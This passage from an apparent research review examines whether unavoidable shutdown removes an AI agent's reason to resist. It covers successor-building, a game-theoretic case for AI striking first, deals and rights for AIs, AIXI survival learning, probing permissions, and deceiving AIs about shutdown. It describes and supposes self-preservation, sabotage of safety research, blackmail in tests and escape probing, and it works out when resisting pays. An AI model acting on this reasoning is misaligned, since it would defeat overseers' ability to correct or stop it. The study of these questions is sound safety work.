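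The AI could work towards the first condition by writing insecure software or doing deliberately poor safety research, which would leave the company more vulnerable to later systems. But this would help any later system that wanted power, including one with incompatible goals. Suppose the successor in the worked example makes its 50 units only if it gains power and shares the agent's goal. If these are independent and each has a 20% chance, the successor is worth 2 units on average, less than the 3 it takes to build. If each has a 25% chance, the successor is worth about 3.1 units, slightly more than it takes to build.

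A successor might have a similar goal by default. Redwood Research considers this close to impossible if the AI's preferences are about itself, for much the same reason that Salib's paper-clip maker would gain nothing from a copy. Two models are also unlikely to end up with the same goal if training could have produced many different ones, and developers could make a match even less likely by changing the training data between models. The AI may not know what it would want after thinking longer about its values, which makes it harder for it to judge whether a successor agrees.

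The weakest part of this argument is the assumption that each model's goal is an independent draw. Successive models from one company may share a lot of training data and methods, which could lead to the same mistakes. If so, the advice to vary the training matters more than the argument suggests, because developers can't count on the goals differing by chance.

The AI could instead help a successor gain power and hope to be rewarded for it. The two can't agree on terms because the successor doesn't exist yet, and by the time it could reward the AI, it would already have had the help. The successor would need to gain power and then decide that rewarding past help was rational. It might do so under some theories of rational choice, but these are controversial, and the early AI would have to accept one of them too. Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris think the AI would generally do better to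 trade with people, who can already negotiate, and this is part of their case for offering deals to such systems.

### Shaping the successor's goals

The AI's remaining option is to influence its successor's training deliberately. How much it could do depends on its job, which might be anything from scoring the successor's answers to running the whole training process. But the developers failed to give this AI the goals they intended, even though they could work openly. Redwood Research sees no clear reason why the AI would do better with its successor, especially if it had to work in secret and with less feedback.

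Salib explains why a copy of the original training objective wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose developers reward a system for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into paper-clip shapes. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is faster and learns to value casting. It makes more paper clips than its creator did, but its creator would consider it a failure. To avoid this, the creator would have to find its own learned goal among billions of parameters and work out how to transfer it. People don't know how to do this either.

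Salib's concern has a precedent. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When they moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

However, a preference can pass from one model to another even if neither understands it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of a small language model to prefer owls and had them continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except digits and punctuation, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the rest. Each copy produced the numbers used to train the next, for ten generations in three separate lines. When asked to choose an animal, the first models mentioned owls every time, the next generation 55.6% of the time, and the tenth 21.1%.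 The original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

This weakens the argument that an AI would need to understand its own goals in order to pass them on, and it also limits how much the AI could expect to achieve. In earlier experiments that Vo and colleagues build on, this kind of transfer worked only when the two models shared a starting point or already behaved alike, and a more capable successor might do neither. The results may also overstate how well the preference lasts, because the researchers chose two of the three lines based on how many of their answers passed the filter. The preference they tested, a fondness for owls, is also much simpler than a plan for the future.

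Detecting an inherited preference may be harder than these percentages suggest. When Vo and colleagues removed the standard instructions that normally precede a question, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift towards the original preference. A developer who checked only the answers could conclude that the preference had disappeared.

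### Why eventual shutdown is too weak a requirement

Requiring an agent to shut down at some point isn't enough if it can delay its shutdown or leave a successor behind. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) use such a requirement in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*. They designate some states as safe, such as being off, and assume that the agent can never leave them. The agent counts as safe if it is certain to reach one of these states in a finite number of steps.

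Gunter and colleagues then ask whether an agent that is safe in one environment will also be safe in a similar one. They prove that if every nearly optimal way of acting in the first environment leads to shutdown within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment, every way of acting that is even closer to optimal leads to shutdown within N + 1 steps on average. This holds only if the new environment has no state that closely resembles shutdown but lets the agent escape. In such a state, the agent might "play dead" for a long time and then start up again. They also prove that even a tiny change to the environment can introduce such a state, after which no nearly optimal agent ever truly shuts down.

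Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees less than it seems to. Gunter and colleagues point out that an agent can resist shutdown temporarily and still meet their definition. They also show that a 1/N chance of shutdown at every step makes any agent count as safe, because it will then shut down within N steps on average. Such a constant, unavoidable risk, discussed earlier, doesn't limit what the agent does in the meantime. The agent in the worked example meets the definition whether or not it builds its successor, since it is off after 10 steps either way.

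*Human Control* sets a stricter standard, called shutdown instructability. The agent must shut down whenever someone asks it to, and it must make sure people ask whenever continuing would do more harm than good. The second requirement rules out misleading people to avoid being asked. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their own definition includes neither requirement.

They suggest that a narrower choice of safe states could close some of the gaps. For example, a state might count as safe only if the agent shut down within five minutes of starting, or without creating any remote subagents. The time limit rules out long delays. The subagent condition is harder to apply, because it may be unclear in practice what counts as creating one. It would also miss the letter in Carlsmith's example, which relies on people who were already there.

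## The view that an agent with nothing to lose is more dangerous

If an agent behaved well because of the threat of shutdown, making shutdown unavoidable removes that restraint as well as the agent's reason to resist.

### When the threat of shutdown works

The threat of shutdown restrains an agent only if good behaviour makes shutdown less likely. Suppose an agent would gain 10 units of whatever it values from misconduct and lose 100 from shutdown. The table shows how the agent's expected net gain from misconduct changes with the risk of shutdown.

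| Risk if it behaves | Risk if it misbehaves | Expected cost of misconduct | Net gain from misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 40 | −30 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 10 |

If an agent's risk of shutdown is above 0.9 even when it behaves well, no threat of shutdown can deter this misconduct, because the threat cannot raise the risk enough, or at all if shutdown is already certain.

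Unavoidable shutdown doesn't always have this effect. The agent in the top row may be unable to reduce its risk of shutdown below 0.1, so it has no reason to resist, but it can easily raise that risk by misbehaving. The threat of shutdown fails to deter misbehavior only when shutdown is close to certain however the agent behaves.

Even then, people can threaten to bring the date forward. A coffee robot that will lose power on Friday still has something to lose if its owner might switch it off on Wednesday. It has less to lose as Friday approaches, but it may also have less to gain by misbehaving. Suppose the robot brings 5 cups an hour and could double that by taking the neighbours' trolley, with a 60% chance that its owner notices and switches it off at once. With n hours left, it can expect to bring 5n cups if it behaves and 4n if it takes the trolley, so the threat deters it right up to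 the deadline.

Now suppose the robot also cares about coffee made after it is shut down, and could weld the coffee machine's switch in place. Welding would produce 30 extra cups after Friday, but carry the same 60% chance of an early shutdown. With n hours left, welding is worth 30 + 2n cups and behaving is worth 5n, so the threat of early shutdown stops working when fewer than 10 hours remain. An agent whose goal outlasts it is therefore more likely to become dangerous near the end, because it has less to lose from an early shutdown but just as much to gain from misbehaving.

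### The last round

Game theorists have studied a similar problem in repeated bargains. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) describe a prisoner's dilemma between a buyer and a seller who have no court to enforce their agreement. If the buyer pays and the seller delivers, each gets a payoff of 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one keeps the bargain, the one who cheats gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

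Suppose two traders know that they will trade exactly ten times. Neither can punish the other for cheating in the tenth round, so both cheat. Nothing they do in the ninth round will change that, so they have no reason to be honest in the ninth either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round, and each trader ends up with 10 instead of the 30 they would have earned by trading honestly.

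Players can keep cooperating if they don't know which round will be the last. Suppose each player cooperates until the other cheats and never cooperates again after that. A player who cheats gains 2 in the current round and loses 2 in every later one, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating if the chance of another round is at least 50%. An unavoidable 1% risk of shutdown at each step leaves that chance at 99%, so cooperation can continue, but it can't if both sides know a fixed shutdown date.

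Reputation can sustain cooperation even when players know which round is the last. Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson showed in 1982 that a small chance that the other player is a reliable cooperator can be enough, because even a selfish player then has a reason to protect its reputation for most of the game. In a simplified version, the buyer thinks the seller either cooperates until the buyer cheats or always cheats. With ten rounds left, the buyer should start by cooperating if she thinks the seller is more than about 5% likely to be the cooperative type. With two rounds left, that probability must be more than 33%.

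People in laboratory experiments behave much like this. Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people each play 25 games of ten rounds, with an anonymous opponent who changed from game to game. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018), who combined earlier experiments with a new one, found that the first defection came earlier as players gained experience. Dal Bó (2005) found that people cooperated more in games that ended at random than in games of the same average length that were fixed at two or four rounds. A system that reasons further ahead than these players might stop cooperating sooner, but the experiments give no direct evidence about AI.

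### The case for striking first

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, argue that people and capable AI systems could end up in a large-scale prisoner's dilemma. They consider systems that can plan strategically, have goals that partly conflict with people's, and might win a conflict with people but not without risk. Under current law, such a system is its owner's property. If it shares 40% of its owner's goals, the owner would rather have a system that shares 80%, and the law would support the owner if the system resisted replacement. A system that understands this should expect its owner to shut it down or retrain it.

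In the model, people and the agent can each attack the other or leave it alone. Attacks by people include shutdown, retraining and total control. The model's numbers are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight and each gets a payoff of 1,000. Each also has a reason to make its attack as decisive as possible, since a surviving opponent could strike back.

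Legal penalties don't deter an AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does, because they can't leave it worse off than it already expects to be. Salib and Goldstein cite the economist George Stigler's observation that once someone faces capital punishment, the threat of more punishment can't deter them.

However, the AI in this model could avoid shutdown by attacking successfully. If no attack could prevent shutdown, the AI would gain from attacking only what it could achieve beforehand or leave behind afterwards, which might be worth far less than 5,000. The case for striking first is therefore strongest when the AI will almost certainly be shut down if it doesn't attack, but a successful attack would prevent it.

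The same qualification applies to the experimental evidence. Salib (2025) argues in *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* that tests in which language models blackmailed an executive to avoid replacement support giving AI systems legal incentives of their own. But those models were trying to get the executive to cancel the replacement, so they were acting as though they could still prevent it.

### Giving the AI something to lose

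Salib and Goldstein think that giving such systems a legal right not to be deleted is too fragile a remedy. A company could respect the right and still hand nearly all of a system's computers to its successor. In their model, the right can make obedience worth 1,500 to the AI, more than the 1,000 it gets by fighting, and leave people with 3,500. But if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to give up at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile. That would leave them with at most 2,999, less than they would get by leaving the AI alone, and an AI that people leave alone does better by attacking. The AI also has reason to doubt that people would keep honouring a right that makes them give up so much.

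Salib and Goldstein would allow AI systems to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A contract not to attack would be useless, because the victim might not survive to enforce it and there might be no courts left. But a court could enforce a contract to exchange computing time for a vaccine design. If each trade is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 trades bring each side more than the 5,000 available from an attack. The AI would then have money and future business to lose, and courts could match penalties to the offence.

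Even in the model, trade doesn't guarantee peace, because a side that expects an attack still does better to attack. Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting the rights early, while people could still control the systems without doing so, because that sacrifice would signal that people mean to cooperate.

The proposal also depends heavily on how long the AI expects to go on trading. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and suggest that including it would just mean more trades were needed. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If each round carries an unavoidable 1% risk of shutdown, an AI can expect a total of only 300 from trades worth 3 each, so no number of rounds would make up for the 5,000. For trade to make up for it, the risk would have to be below 0.06% per round. More valuable trades would allow for a higher risk, but a remedy based on long-term trade is unlikely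 to work on an AI that expects to be shut down soon.

A second assumption makes cooperation look more stable than it is. In Salib and Goldstein's three-round example, each round of trade is worth 4 and a successful attack is worth 10. They assume that an attacker's total is fixed at 10, whatever it earned before, so trading in all three rounds earns more, at 12. If the attacker could keep the 8 it earned in the first two rounds, attacking in the last round would bring its total to 18. The known last round would then undermine cooperation, as it does for the buyer and seller. Salib and Goldstein note that cooperation requires a game with no predetermined end.

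In *44*, a podcast interview, Filan (2025) pressed Salib on this point. If AI improves faster than people do, both sides may foresee a day when it can take everything. People then have a reason to attack while they still can, and the AI has a reason to attack before they do. Salib agreed that if a war in the near future were predictable, it would start now, and said people should be "medium worried" about this. But he replied that countries and companies mostly behave as though cooperation could continue indefinitely. For example, the United States could seize Guatemala's natural resources, but finds trade cheaper.

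His other reply is that an AI could benefit from trade even if it were better than people at everything. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She would lose $500 of legal work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long. Similarly, an AI that mostly wants to find prime numbers might pay people to look after its computers.

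Trade between people and AI could fail in several ways. Salib accepted Filan's points that the wages might be too low to live on, and that explaining a job to people might use more of the AI's resources than doing it. People and AI might also compete for the same scarce resource. If the AI were short of chips, hiring people could save it some, but if it were short of energy, keeping people alive would use up what it needed most. Salib also conceded that both sides must believe trade could continue indefinitely, which is hard when the AI is improving quickly.

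Filan also asked whether reputation could replace contracts. Salib thought reputation works best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that it wouldn't stop an owner from legally emptying an AI's account.

The most direct objection to these rights is that they could help a dangerous system gather resources until it no longer needed to cooperate. Salib and Goldstein answer that, in their model, a moderately powerful AI without rights attacks anyway, so rights can only prevent or postpone the conflict. They accept that a postponed conflict might be worse, and would forbid such systems from improving themselves without human oversight or from investing in weapons. They also oppose giving these systems rights to reproduce or to full privacy. Their answer depends on conflict being nearly certain without rights. If people could keep such a system under control by other means, granting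 it property could create a new danger.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI should own its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, and the computing resources it needs to exist. The company could then no longer decide to shut it down. The paper considers the objection that a superintelligent AI might accept this arrangement only at first, and replies that AI systems would also want the arrangement to protect them from each other. This reply is weakest for a system strong enough to protect itself.

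### Making a deal with a weak AI

An AI with little to lose may still prefer a deal to a fight if it is too weak to win. If it expects its developers to replace it soon and has little chance of influencing what comes next, even a modest offer may be better than its alternatives. Redwood Research bases its proposal for deals with AIs on this reasoning, and has in mind systems with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future.

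For example, suppose an AI has a 1% chance of seizing something worth 1,000 to it. That chance is worth 10 on average, so the AI should accept an offer worth 50 if it thinks people are more than 20% likely to honor it. If its chance of success were 10%, the attempt would be worth 100, and it would refuse the offer even if it fully trusted them.

In return for payment, the AI might reveal that its goals aren't the ones its developers intended, do honest work on safety, or help monitor later systems. Redwood Research suggests paying a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The AI could spend the money as it liked, provided this did no harm. Most of it would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had done what it agreed to do.

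A deal like this can restore deterrence even when shutdown is certain. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 50% chance that the promised payment of 50 will arrive, so the deal is worth 25 to it. Misconduct that would gain it 10 is then a bad choice if there is more than a 40% chance that people will find out and withhold the payment. But a payment that arrives after the shutdown is worth nothing to an AI that cares only about what it does itself, unless someone will run it again.

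Redwood Research regards credibility as the main obstacle to deals with AIs. An AI can't sue, and once it has helped, people could save money by breaking their promise. This is the last-round problem, except that people, rather than the AI, have the incentive to defect. The AI also has reason to doubt that the offer is real, since developers may train models on invented facts. A larger payment can make up for some doubt, but an implausibly large one makes the offer harder to believe. Negotiating is also risky for the AI, because its developers can keep and use what it reveals, while the AI will by default forget the conversation.

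The foundation would help, since the AI would have to trust the foundation's trustees more than the company. A company that expects to deal with many later models may also have a reason to pay, because those models can learn how it treated earlier ones. It would then have a reputation to protect after the first AI is gone.

Even a credible offer would fail with some systems. An AI might want something that people would never agree to provide, or care too little about the future to wait for payment. It might accept a deal in one conversation and not follow it in the next. A harmless model might pretend to have bad goals to collect the money, and a model that did have them might be unable to prove it. The proposal also works only while systems are capable enough to be worth paying but too weak to do better by seizing power, and rapid progress could make that period very short.

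Another worry is that paying a potentially hostile AI resembles paying a ransom. The comparison is misleading if the AI would have had the same goals without the prospect of payment. Refusing to pay ransoms discourages kidnapping, but refusing to make deals doesn't stop training from producing bad goals by accident. Rewarding models for making threats could still be a mistake, which is a reason to pay them for verifiable help instead.

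### Keeping retired models

To settle a deal with an AI years later, people must keep its weights so that they can check what it did and perhaps run it again. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has promised to keep its models' weights for reasons other than such deals. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on 4 November 2025, covers all publicly released models, and future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic also promises to interview models when it retires them and record their preferences about later models, but it does not commit to acting on those preferences.

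Anthropic gives safety as one reason for changing how it retires models, because some Claude models behaved badly in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. It also mentions users who are attached to particular models, research on older models, and the more speculative possibility that retirement matters to the models' welfare. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its retirement. It asked the company to standardise the interviews and give users more support, and Anthropic has since developed a standard interview procedure and published a pilot support page.

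Anthropic still retires models. Claude Opus 3 was the first to go through the full retirement process, on 5 January 2026, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. *Model deprecations*, Anthropic's guide for developers, explains that retirements free up capacity for new models. It also says that Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date.

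Keeping an agent's weights may barely reduce what it loses in a shutdown, because a stored model does no work. Suppose an agent would lose 100 units of value if it were shut down and deleted, and storage gives it a 10% chance of running again and achieving half of what it otherwise would have. Its expected loss falls only to 95. An agent that mainly cares whether its weights exist would lose almost nothing, but one that wants to achieve something in the world is in much the same position as Salib and Goldstein's AI, which has a right not to be deleted but hardly any computers to run on.

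Running old models occasionally would do more for such an agent than only preserving their weights. In a discussion of *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, one reader suggested restarting them from time to time. Another objected that this would have most of the costs of keeping them running and few of the benefits. The reply was that most of the cost comes from serving millions of users, so a monthly run would need very little computing power, though maintaining the supporting software might cost more.

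A shutdown with a planned restart is a pause, and this distinction also matters in the legal debate over AI rights. Yoshua Bengio, Yuval Harari, Mustafa Suleyman and Max Tegmark have worried that such rights would make it harder to shut AI systems down. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, reply that US law could allow people to suspend even an AI with a right to continued existence, as long as they stored its weights and current state. They compare suspension to quarantine or pretrial detention, and consider permanent deletion harder to justify. They don't propose such rights for current systems, but they suggest that a future system might cooperate more readily with a suspension it could expect to survive.

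A milder outcome gives the agent less reason to resist, but it also deters misconduct less. If people resume a suspended agent 95% of the time, and the agent loses nothing from the delay itself, its expected loss from suspension is only 5 out of 100. That wouldn't deter misconduct worth 10 to the agent, even if suspension were certain to follow.

Making the restart depend on good behaviour would avoid this trade-off. Anthropic's promise to keep weights covers every released model, however it behaved, so it gives a model no added reason to behave well. Suppose a company will certainly shut an agent down, but the agent has a 50% chance of a restart that recovers the full 100 if it behaves well and no chance if it misbehaves. Misbehaving would gain it 10 but lose it 50 on average. For this to deter misconduct, the agent would have to believe that people could later find out what it had done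 and would keep their promise after shutting it down.

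## Whether an agent can be certain that shutdown is unavoidable

How much an agent would lose by shutting down matters unless its leverage is exactly zero. Suppose the coffee robot thinks that locking the side room would lower its chance of shutdown by only 0.1 percentage points, and that finding the key would take time in which it could bring 3 cups. If shutdown would prevent it from bringing 20 cups, the attempt gains 0.02 cups on average and loses 3. If shutdown would prevent it from bringing 20,000 cups, the attempt gains 20 on average and still loses 3. Whether unavoidable shutdown removes the reason to resist therefore depends on what the agent believes about its leverage, and an agent may never be sure that it has none.

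### How small a chance is worth taking

In the earlier extension of Saklakov's model, suppose that an attempt to remove the risk of shutdown works with probability q, and that a failure leaves the agent under the same risk as before. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk per step, the expected gain from trying is

49.75qr − r − C,

where the r on its own is the reward for the step that the attempt takes up. With C at zero, this gives the 2% threshold mentioned earlier. With C at 4r, the threshold is about 10%.

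A shorter horizon also raises the threshold, because the agent puts less value on the later steps that a success would secure. In the table, the risk stays at 1% per step and only the discount factor changes.

| Discount factor | Value of success minus value of failure | Break-even q if C is 0 | Break-even q if C is 4r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 909r | 0.11% | 0.55% |
| 0.99 | 49.75r | 2.0% | 10% |
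| 0.98 | 16.4r | 6.1% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 3.2r | 31% | never worthwhile |
| 0.9 | 0.8r | never worthwhile | never worthwhile |

An agent doesn't need to be certain that it can't escape, but a patient one needs to be very nearly certain, because the threshold approaches zero as the discount factor approaches 1. The thresholds stay the same if the agent can try again after a failure, provided each attempt is equally likely to work.

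### What an agent learns by surviving

An agent might become more certain through experience. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study what AIXI, an idealised agent that no real computer could run, can learn from experience. AIXI starts with a class of possible environments that includes every computable one, and gives each some weight, with more for simpler ones. It updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it receives observations and rewards, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. For any given shutdown, some of these environments contain a way to avoid it, so AIXI never starts out certain that the shutdown is unavoidable.

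In some of the environments, the probabilities of everything the agent might observe next add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the chance that the agent dies, because an agent that receives no further observations can take no further actions.

They then compare a risky environment with a safe twin, which produces the same observations in the same proportions but in which the agent never dies. Suppose the risky environment carries a 1% chance of death at each step. Any observation the agent survives to make is slightly more probable in the safe twin, so each one multiplies the odds of the risky environment relative to its twin by 0.99. By their Theorem 10, these odds can never rise, because only the agent's death would favour the risky environment, and the agent can't learn from its death.

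An agent that starts out thinking the two environments equally likely will, if it survives 100 steps, put the chance that it is in the risky one at 27%. After 500 steps, it will put that chance below 1%. This reasoning is sound, because if 10,000 such agents start in each environment, only about 66 of those in the risky one last 500 steps, so nearly all the survivors are in the safe one. However, the 66 survivors in the risky environment are just as confident that they are in the safe one.

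Theorem 11 shows that even in a risky environment, AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying at the next step tends to zero over time, whatever actions it takes. The proof relies on AIXI's particular way of weighting environments, while Theorem 10 holds for any agent of this kind that considers both twins. Theorem 11 is also less informative than it looks, because an agent with a constant 1% risk of dying at every step is certain to die eventually and never reaches the limit.

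The exception is risks that the agent never takes. Suppose one action is always safe and another is jumping off a cliff. AIXI never jumps, so it never gets evidence about whether the cliff is deadly. It becomes confident that it will go on living but may still believe that jumping would kill it.

Survival can make an agent less inclined to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent could certainly remove a 1% per-step risk of shutdown, but believes only with probability b that the risk exists. Its gain from removing the risk is 49.75br − r − C, the earlier formula with b in place of q. If b starts at 50%, surviving about 387 steps lowers it enough that the attempt is no longer worthwhile, even if C is zero. The agent stops resisting because it has come to doubt that anyone will shut it down, not because it has learned that shutdown is unavoidable.

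For an agent that does resist, survival has the opposite effect, making it more confident that resistance works. Suppose the coffee robot is 10% sure that locking the side room works, and each day there is a 50% chance that its owner comes to scrap it. If it locks the room every day and is still on after four days, it should be 64% sure that locking works. If the owner had used a spare key, the robot would be off and unable to lower its estimate. It can never learn from the most important failures, those that end in shutdown, though it can learn from others, such as a key that won't turn.

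It is unclear how literally to take the results about AIXI. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) suggest that the missing probability may only mean that a hypothesis has stopped making predictions, and they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a chance of death. They propose treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and consider an agent that assumes the worst. If rewards can be zero but never negative, the worst is a reward of zero forever, so this agent values its options, and so chooses, exactly as if the missing probability were a chance of death. It would be harder, though, to say that the agent had come to believe in its own survival.

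AIXI also treats itself as outside its environment. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter compare it to a person playing a video game, where nothing in the game can reprogram the player. A real system runs on a computer that people can unplug, and it may know this.

### Records of other systems

Real systems can also learn about shutdown from what happened to others. A language model's training text may include companies' notices withdrawing earlier models, which describe a kind of event that the model could never observe in its own case.

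Such records don't refute Theorem 10. An AIXI that read them could still favour a safe twin in which people shut down every system except the AIXI itself, because that twin predicts the same records. The records help only an agent that assumes it resembles the systems it reads about. That assumption is reasonable for a model that shares a developer and a data centre with its predecessors, and it gives the agent much better evidence about shutdown than its own survival does.

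Records of failed resistance would be direct evidence about q. Suppose an agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then reads about n attempts that all failed. It should give the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of working. With a discount factor of 0.99 and C at zero, it would need to read about 48 failures before an attempt stopped being worthwhile. Raising C to 4r would reduce that number to eight, while keeping C at zero and raising the discount factor to 0.999 would increase it to about 900. The agent might also give the records less weight, because an escape that nobody noticed would leave no record, and because it might be more capable than the systems that failed.

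### When it pays to check

An agent that wouldn't risk an attempt may still have a reason to find out whether one would work. Suppose C is 4r and q is 5%, so that trying without checking first would lose the agent about 2.5r on average. If it could first learn for certain whether the attempt would succeed, it would try only in that case and gain 44.75r. A 5% chance of this is worth about 2.2r, so checking is worthwhile if it would lose the agent less than that.

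Checking first therefore greatly lowers the threshold if it gives up little reward. If checking means giving up half a step's reward, it is worthwhile whenever q is above about 1.1%, compared with 10% for a blind attempt. Checking is worth most, about 4.5r, when q is 10%. Above that, it is valuable because it can spare the agent a futile attempt, and its value falls to 2.5r when q is 50%.

An agent that is unsure whether its shutdown is fixed may try doors or test its permissions to find out, even though it would comply if it had to decide at once. This probing could itself do damage, and an observer might not be able to tell it from preparation for an escape. If the shutdown really is fixed, people can discourage probing by making the evidence easy to see, as when a robot has watched its owner use the spare key and so has little reason to test the lock.

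*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) distinguishes between valuing control of something and having an incentive to control it. An agent can have the incentive only if it has some influence over that thing within the model. The coffee robot may value control of the office's power supply but have no incentive to control it. If the robot finds the fuse box, the model has left out an action, and any prediction based on the model may fail.

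*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) describes such a failure in a system that works out what a person wants by observing them. The person has a shutdown button that overrides whatever the system chooses to do, so the system can't disobey once the button is pressed. But shutdown is unavoidable only after that point. If the system has learned the wrong goal and discovers that it can stay out of situations in which the person could press the button, at only a small loss, it will do so.

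### Telling an agent that shutdown is certain when it isn't

If the agent's beliefs determine whether it resists, people might try telling it that shutdown is unavoidable even when it isn't. They would have to word the claim so that the agent believes resisting is futile, not just that someone intends to shut it down. As Thorstad notes, a request to shut down raises the agent's estimate of the chance that someone will press the button, and an announcement that shutdown is certain would do the same. In the first coffee example, the owner came with probability 0.5, and locking the room cut the chance of shutdown to 0.1, so the lock failed one time in five. If the announcement convinces the robot that its owner will definitely come, but not that the lock is useless, locking the room cuts the chance of shutdown from 1 to 0.2, and the gain from locking it rises from 5 cups to 13.

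It may be hard to make a model believe that shutdown is unavoidable. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to give a language model 24 false beliefs, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. When they put a false claim in the model's instructions, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when they told the model to think from first principles or had another model argue against the claim. When they instead trained the model on thousands of invented documents, most of the beliefs survived both tests. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were more fragile. One model used a false law of gravity to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

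Slocum and colleagues didn't test beliefs about a model's own shutdown. Those beliefs might be harder to maintain because an agent has more reason to check them. It could gain a lot by discovering that it can avoid shutdown, while it loses little by believing the wrong oven temperature.

If the agent discovers the lie, people may be worse off than if they had said nothing. With C at 4r, an agent that put its chances of success at 5% would have complied without the lie. But it may now infer that people lied because an attempt would probably work. If this raises its estimate to 80%, trying is worth almost 35r.

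The discovery also makes true statements less believable. Suppose another agent initially thinks there is a 30% chance that its shutdown is avoidable, and people tell it that shutdown is unavoidable. The agent assumes that they would always say this if it were true, and might also say it if it were false. With C at 4r, the statement stops a blind attempt only if the agent thinks people would lie less than about 26% of the time when shutdown was avoidable. With C at zero, the figure is about 5%. If people always make the claim, the agent learns nothing from it, and a shutdown that really is unavoidable no longer discourages resistance.

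Lying to an AI about whether shutdown is unavoidable could also weaken its trust in promises of payment, which it already has reason to doubt, though perhaps not every lie would. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* argues that people could mislead an AI about its situation and the safety measures around it without ruining their credibility, as long as they stay honest when they negotiate. On this view, a false claim about a locked door might be acceptable. But a false claim can't be separated from the negotiation if it is part of an offer. If an AI accepts a small payment because it was falsely told that it would be shut down whatever it did, it has been misled about whether the deal is a good one.

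Redwood Research also suggests telling the AI that some of what it has seen about safety measures is false, without saying which parts. This can't bring q down to zero, and the uncertainty gives the AI a reason to check, but the AI has not been deceived, so there is no lie for it to uncover.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) proposes that a company reserve a special pair of tags for statements in which it promises not to deceive its models. The company would filter the tags out of users' messages, log their use, and publish quarterly reports on whether it had followed the policy. It could use the tags to tell a model truthfully that a shutdown was unavoidable. Forethought says that a missing tag shouldn't normally count as evidence of deception. That rule would be hard to maintain for claims about shutdown, because a model that knew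 about the tags might wonder why such an important claim didn't have them.

### Making resistance unprofitable

People may only need the agent to believe that trying to escape would leave it worse off, not that escape is impossible. They can bring this about by making attempts less likely to succeed or by making them use more resources. In a discussion of *The Shutdown Problem: Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, its author argues that designers can be fairly confident that an agent believes resisting shutdown uses up resources, since it would need such beliefs to do well in training. For an agent that believes this, C is above zero, so its threshold is above the 2% in the example.

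What happens after a failed attempt makes a larger difference. The calculations so far assume that the agent carries on as before. If people would instead shut it down at once, failure is worth only −C, and the break-even q rises from 2% to 51% even with C at zero. A 10% chance of immediate shutdown would raise it to about 11%. The break-even q rises because the agent expects about 50 steps' worth of reward if it complies, which it would lose by being shut down. If people were going to switch it off at the next step anyway, it would have almost nothing to lose by failing.

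This reply is the strongest answer to the objection that no agent can be certain, but it requires the people in charge to know more. When the agent has zero leverage, they don't need to know how patient it is or how much it could achieve by continuing. When it has a small chance of escape, both affect the threshold, as does how difficult it is to find out more. They also need to know what the agent believes. If an attempt has a 1% chance of working but the agent thinks the chance is 15%, it will probably try and fail, and may do harm by trying.

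To allow for errors in such estimates, Saklakov suggests treating an incentive to resist as significant only if it exceeds 5% of the value of complying, though he calls the figure somewhat arbitrary. But an agent that would gain 1% by resisting still has a reason to do it, so for safety, designers should want resistance to leave the agent at least 5% worse off than complying would. With a discount factor of 0.99 and C at 4r, that means keeping the agent's estimate of q below about 5%, half the break-even chance.

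## What experiments on language models show

All three views assume that an agent acts on what it stands to gain or lose. A language model might instead resist shutdown because it imitates stories about rebellious machines or has misread its instructions. It might then resist just as often even if shutdown were unavoidable.

Researchers can test this by giving a model tools and a simulated workplace, changing one feature of the situation, and counting how often the model's behaviour changes.

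### When resisting is useful

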